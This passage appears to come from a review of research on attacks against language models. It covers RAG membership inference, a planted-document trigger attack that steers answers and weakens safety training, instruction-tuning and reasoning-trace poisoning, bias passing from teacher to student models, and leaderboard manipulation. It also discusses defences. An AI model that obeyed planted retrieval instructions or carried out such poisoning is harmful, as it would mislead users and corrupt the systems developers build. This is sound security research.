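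Most models had not memorized most of the books. But passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time made up 43.26% of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure was 0.12%. An average over many books would hide this difference, which matters in court because copyright claims concern particular works. Cooper and colleagues also checked books published after the model's training and found that it had memorized only standard notices and popular quotations from them.

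### Questioning a document store

A company can keep private documents out of a language model's training data and still let the model use them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches relevant documents from a separate store and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Differentially private training can't protect these documents, because the model receives them after training.

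Naseh, Peng and colleagues, including Chaudhari, showed in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) how an outsider can find out whether a particular document is in the store. Unlike the earlier Phantom attack, this one doesn't add anything to the store. The attacker already has a copy of the document and might, for example, want to know whether a company is using it without permission.

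Earlier attacks typically quoted part of the document and asked the system to repeat or complete it, or asked whether it was there. Such requests are easy to spot. A detector based on GPT-4o flagged between 63% and 100% of the queries from three earlier membership attacks. Naseh and colleagues instead ask ordinary questions that are hard to answer without the document. For a paper about a sensor for ball-shaped robots, one question is whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell. The same detector flagged 1.2% of these queries, and a commercial filter flagged 5%.

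The attacker has one language model write a short description of the document and 30 yes-or-no questions about it. A second model, given the document, answers the questions to produce an answer key. The attacker then puts each question to the RAG system after the description, which helps the system fetch the right document. Correct answers raise the score and "I don't know" lowers it, because a system that has the document should rarely give that answer. The attacker uses scores for documents known to be absent to set the threshold. The process costs about two cents per document.

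The researchers tested four language models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on three collections of scientific and medical documents. A document from the store scored higher than one from outside it 93% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and collection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 26% and 91% of stored documents. With Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier attack, in which the system is asked to fill in missing words, identified more stored documents at this rate on two of the three collections, but the detectors caught more than 90% of its queries.

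Most false alarms happen when the system can answer without the document, either because the store contains a similar one or because the model learned the facts in training. The attack is therefore less reliable for well-known material. It also needs documents with enough specific detail for 30 questions, so a note of two or three lines may be too short. Its accuracy falls as the system fetches more documents per question, probably because the model has more text to search through.

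Naseh and colleagues argue that defending against the attack is hard, because a system that gives worse answers about its own documents no longer serves its purpose. But the filters they tested check one query at a time. A filter that checked a user's queries together might detect 30 yes-or-no questions that all begin with the same description.

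## Poisoning attacks on language models

An outsider who can add a document to a RAG store may be able to change the answers that other people get. Attackers could also tamper with the examples that developers use to train a language model further, or offer developers a finished model to download. Since 2024, Chaudhari and his co-authors have tested all three kinds of attack. Most of the attacks worked in the laboratory, so the danger in practice depends largely on how easily an attacker could be in a position to carry them out.

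### One document in a store

In *Phantom* (2024), Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues planted a single document in a RAG system's store. An ordinary name that users are likely to mention anyway, such as a company's or a celebrity's, triggers the attack. A journal version of the paper followed in 2026.

The attack has two stages and doesn't require the attacker to change the model. A RAG system turns every question and stored passage into a list of numbers, then fetches the passages whose numbers best match the question's. The researchers adjusted their document to match questions containing the trigger but not other questions, so most users would never encounter it. Once the system fetches the document, an instruction inside it steers the model's answer. A bare instruction didn't work on some models, so for those the researchers added text that weakened the effect of the model's safety training.

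The main tests used Vicuna, Llama 3 and two versions of Gemma, all open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the goal was a hostile opinion of Amazon, LeBron James or the Xbox, the attack succeeded on 80% to 96% of questions, and the models never gave such answers without it. When the goal was a refusal to answer, the rate was 67% to 100%, but this overstates the effect because the Gemma models already refused about half of the questions without the attack. On questions about Spotify, the larger Gemma's refusal rate rose only from 57% to 67%. The attack succeeded less often when the goal was harmful. Vicuna insulted the user in 52% of cases, and Llama 3 produced a death threat in 28%. Each figure comes from only 25 questions, repeated three times, and newer models may behave differently.

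In these tests the attacker knew which model and retrieval software the system used, which is realistic for a system built from public parts. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested the attack on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions from files on the user's own computer, without knowing how its retrieval worked. One planted document made the program disparage the Xbox, and another made it print out emails from its document store. These results show that the attack can work on a real product, but not how often. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA.

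An attacker could easily get the document into the system by emailing it to the victim or, if the system reads the web, putting it on a public page. This attack assumes less access than any other in Chaudhari's work on language models.

### Ten examples in a thousand

Poisoning a model's training takes more effort, because the attacker's examples must get into a dataset that a developer uses. The usual target is instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and good replies. Developers often download these pairs from public sites or buy them from vendors.

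Sun and colleagues built *PoisonForge* to test how much the success of such an attack depends on its details. They trained 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples plus ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all came from one task, such as writing a poem for a given title, and each reply contained a planted word, such as the name of a country. The task itself set off the behaviour, without a separate trigger.

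With the best version of the poison for each model, 11 of the 12 models used the planted content in more than 70% of their poems. The average over all 16 versions was 38.8%. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%. An attacker who can't experiment on the victim's model should expect results closer to the averages.

Some attackers could do better by planning which settings to use. Sun and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from an attack's settings whether its success would be high, medium or low. On the two story tasks, which it hadn't seen in training, it was right 75% and 83% of the time. But most attacks on those tasks do badly, so a program that always predicted "low" might score nearly as well.

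The models could also learn a general rule from the ten examples. In one version, the poisoned poems mentioned seven different years, and the trained models used 39 on average, most of them new. But with people's names, the models mainly repeated two or three they had seen. On other tasks, the planted content appeared in fewer than one answer in 200 on average, and benchmark scores changed by about one percentage point, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the attack.

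Developers usually train a model to predict only the reply in each example. When Sun and colleagues trained three of the models to predict the request as well, the average attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

Another result looks even better for defenders but is less reliable. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers trained all the parameters. But the full training also used a learning rate one tenth as high, so each example changed the model less. In the distillation experiments described below, several attacks succeeded even when the researchers trained all the parameters.

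### Number or share

Ten poisoned examples in 1,000 is a poisoning rate of 1%. If an attacker always needed 1%, a developer with a million examples would be much safer, because the attacker would have to supply 10,000 of them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training text. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training text that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.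 For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what *PoisonForge* tests. If the pattern also holds in the *PoisonForge* setting, ten examples might be enough even in a much larger dataset. Sun and colleagues kept the number of ordinary examples fixed, so they did not test this.

Anthropic cautions that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful goals. It also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting chosen text into a company's training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed.

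### From teacher to student

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so a poisoned teacher could affect the student even if the student's developer never handles poisoned data. In their 2025 paper on distillation, Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned the teacher during instruction tuning and measured the effect on the student. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chaudhari ran all the experiments.

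The teacher, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, was trained on 10,000 examples. The student, with 2 billion, was trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 requests. In the targeted mode, the attacker wants to affect a single task. When 25 of the teacher's training examples (0.25%) were poisoned, advertisements for a fictitious company appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's summaries of product reviews and 76.9% of the student's. They did not appear in either model's responses to other tasks, even similar ones such as summarizing film reviews.

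In the untargeted mode, the attacker spreads 50 poisoned examples over many tasks so that the advertisement appears as widely as possible. This is easier to notice but affects more tasks, including ones that neither model was trained on.

| Test | Biased answers, teacher | Biased answers, student |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, targeted | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Advertisement, untargeted, tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
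| Advertisement, untargeted, unseen tasks | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Phishing link, targeted | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Children's poems always set in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes added to recipe summaries | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Code that creates guessable passwords | 75.8% | 88.5% |

The best-known comparison, 69.4% for the teacher against 76.9% for the student, is weak evidence of amplification. Chance could explain the difference, because the spread over three runs was 9.8 percentage points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. The rise from 5.6% to 33.4% on unseen tasks is too large for chance to explain. The student also had the higher rate with every other pair of models and every other kind of bias in the table. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 29-fold increase from 1.6% to 46.8%, is so large mainly because the starting rate was low.

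Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, without developing the explanation, that the bias is amplified because a student model trained on biased examples from many tasks learns to apply the bias to new ones. They also found that the company's name ranked among the poisoned model's most likely next words. In the targeted mode, a student trained on the teacher's word probabilities as well as its finished text showed about four percentage points more bias than one trained on the text alone.

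A simpler reason may be that the student was trained on far more biased examples than the teacher. In the untargeted mode, the teacher was trained on 50 poisoned examples, then put the advertisement into roughly 69% of the 5,000 answers it wrote for the student, or about 3,500. In the targeted mode, the student would have been trained on about 350 biased summaries, compared with the teacher's 25.

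This would also fit a result that seems to contradict the paper. *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, reports that existing backdoors mostly fail to pass from teacher to student. Their triggers are words that rarely appear in normal text, so the teacher rarely produces the planted behaviour in the student's training data. In the targeted attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, the task serves as the trigger, and the student's developer has the teacher perform it hundreds of times.

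The attacker must therefore guess what the student will learn. In the experiments, this is easy because the attacker has sample requests from the student's own tasks. According to the paper, companies buy instruction data from vendors who hire remote contractors, and an attacker could pay some of these contractors to add biased examples. Bribing contractors is plausible, but it is harder than emailing someone a file. Predicting which tasks a future customer will choose for distillation is harder still, except for common ones such as summaries.

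### Poison in the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers. Developers train models to do this with public collections of reasoning traces. The most popular collection had about 76,000 downloads a month when Chaudhari and his co-authors checked. A trace can run to thousands of words and often digresses, so few people read one closely.

In *Thought-Transfer*, the attacker changes only the traces and leaves the questions and final answers correct. Chaudhari proposed the problem. In most tests, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters learned from 1,000 examples, ten of which were chemistry problems with altered traces. The researchers then asked the model about topics that none of the training questions covered.

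| Attacker's goal | Altered examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictitious chemistry textbook | Chemistry | 79% |
| Teach a false idea about a chemical property | Chemistry | 43% |
| Recommend a particular VPN, a service that hides internet traffic | Chemistry | 69% |
| Exaggerate the anonymity a VPN gives | Chemistry | 22% |
| Add an unverified library to web-scraping code | Other programming tasks | 98% |

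The abstract gives success rates of over 70%, but only the textbook and the code library reached that level. For online privacy, the only truly unrelated subject, the rates were 69% and 22%. The altered traces also discuss the product or the false idea directly, so the model doesn't need to infer a link between chemistry and VPNs. The experiment does show that a passage hidden in a chemistry solution can change the advice a model gives about privacy.

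Chaudhari and colleagues also report that the poisoned data raised benchmark scores by 10% to 15%, which would tempt developers to use it. They measured this gain against the model before it trained on any reasoning traces. In the VPN advertising test, for example, the score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, it rose from 20.0% to 33.3%, or four more correct answers. With the exaggerated VPN claims, the gain on a set of science questions was only about six percentage points.

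Comparison with a model trained on clean traces isolates the effect of the poison. Scores stayed about the same as the poisoning rate rose from zero to 2%, so the gain comes from the clean traces. A developer who downloaded the poisoned collection would still see an improvement and might trust the collection. Training on the traces lowered the scores of models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so developers of those models would not have this reason to use it.

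Four months earlier, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, including Chaudhari, had reported a more reassuring result in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to drift from one mathematics problem to another in the middle of its reasoning. At the largest dose, more than 200 poisoned examples, 64% of the reasoning traces drifted, but only 14% of the final answers did. The model answered 68% of problems correctly, compared with 73% at a dose too small to affect the traces.

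Foerster and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the model often detects a problem and returns to a sound method. The second is that the written trace may not be the reasoning that produces the answer. When the model began its final answer, it tended to go back to its usual logic, regardless of what the trace contained.

The attackers' different goals help reconcile the two papers. Foerster and colleagues tried to override mathematics that the model already knew, whereas a textbook recommendation contradicts nothing and so gives the model no error to detect. Success rates were also much lower when the *Thought-Transfer* attacker tried to instil false ideas. Longer reasoning at first cut the success rate of the chemistry falsehood by 12%, but the rate rose again when the model reasoned for longer still. The textbook advertisement's success rate stayed near 80% throughout.

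More training on clean data didn't help much either. It changed the success rate from 81% to 80%.

The assumed access is realistic in that anyone can upload a collection of traces, but the attacker must still get developers to choose it over well-known ones.

### Poisoned models on leaderboards

Public leaderboards could help an attacker get developers to use a malicious model, because developers consult these rankings when choosing which model to download. A high rank can make an unknown model popular. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can add harmful behaviour to a model without lowering its rank. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2026.

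The researchers did this for models that write text, turn text into speech, make images, and produce the lists of numbers that RAG systems use to find documents. On leaderboards that rank models by public votes on anonymous outputs, an attacker who can recognize the poisoned model's outputs can vote for it.

This attacker controls the model's entire training, which is far more power than attackers have in the other papers, but doesn't need access to anyone else's data. The attacker mainly needs a model good enough to rank highly, and could start from a strong open one. The victim must then choose to download the attacker's model.

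### Defences

Standard filters did poorly against these attacks. One common filter flags text that a language model scores as unlikely, but in the distillation experiments the poisoned examples scored as more likely than the ordinary ones. Detectors for offensive language found nothing because the advertisements weren't offensive. For *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each trace's consistency. At a setting that wrongly rejected 14% of clean traces, this check caught only 18% of those poisoned by the main method. In October 2025, Chaudhari also co-wrote a paper with researchers from several laboratories on testing defences against attackers who adapt to them.

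These attacks are hard to defend against because the defender doesn't know which bias to look for. In the distillation paper, Chaudhari and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a good answer to each task may contain. For example, summaries of product reviews shouldn't suggest other products, and code should use only libraries from an approved list. An automatic checker for each task would flag examples that break the rules, and people would review those before training.

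The researchers didn't test this proposal. It seems well suited to summaries and code, where an unwanted addition stands out. It would be less effective against the poisoned poems in *PoisonForge*, because a poem can mention any country without seeming odd, and a reader would have to compare many poems to notice that the same country kept appearing.

For document stores, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest controlling who can add files and recording where each one came from. Both measures restrict what the store can contain, and it isn't clear who would vouch for the sources. Other researchers developed a method in which the model answers separately from each document and then combines the answers. This limits the influence of one bad document, much as SafeNet limits the influence of one bad data owner. The limit is mathematically guaranteed, but the method takes more computation and probably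 makes the answers less useful, particularly when a good answer depends on facts from several documents.
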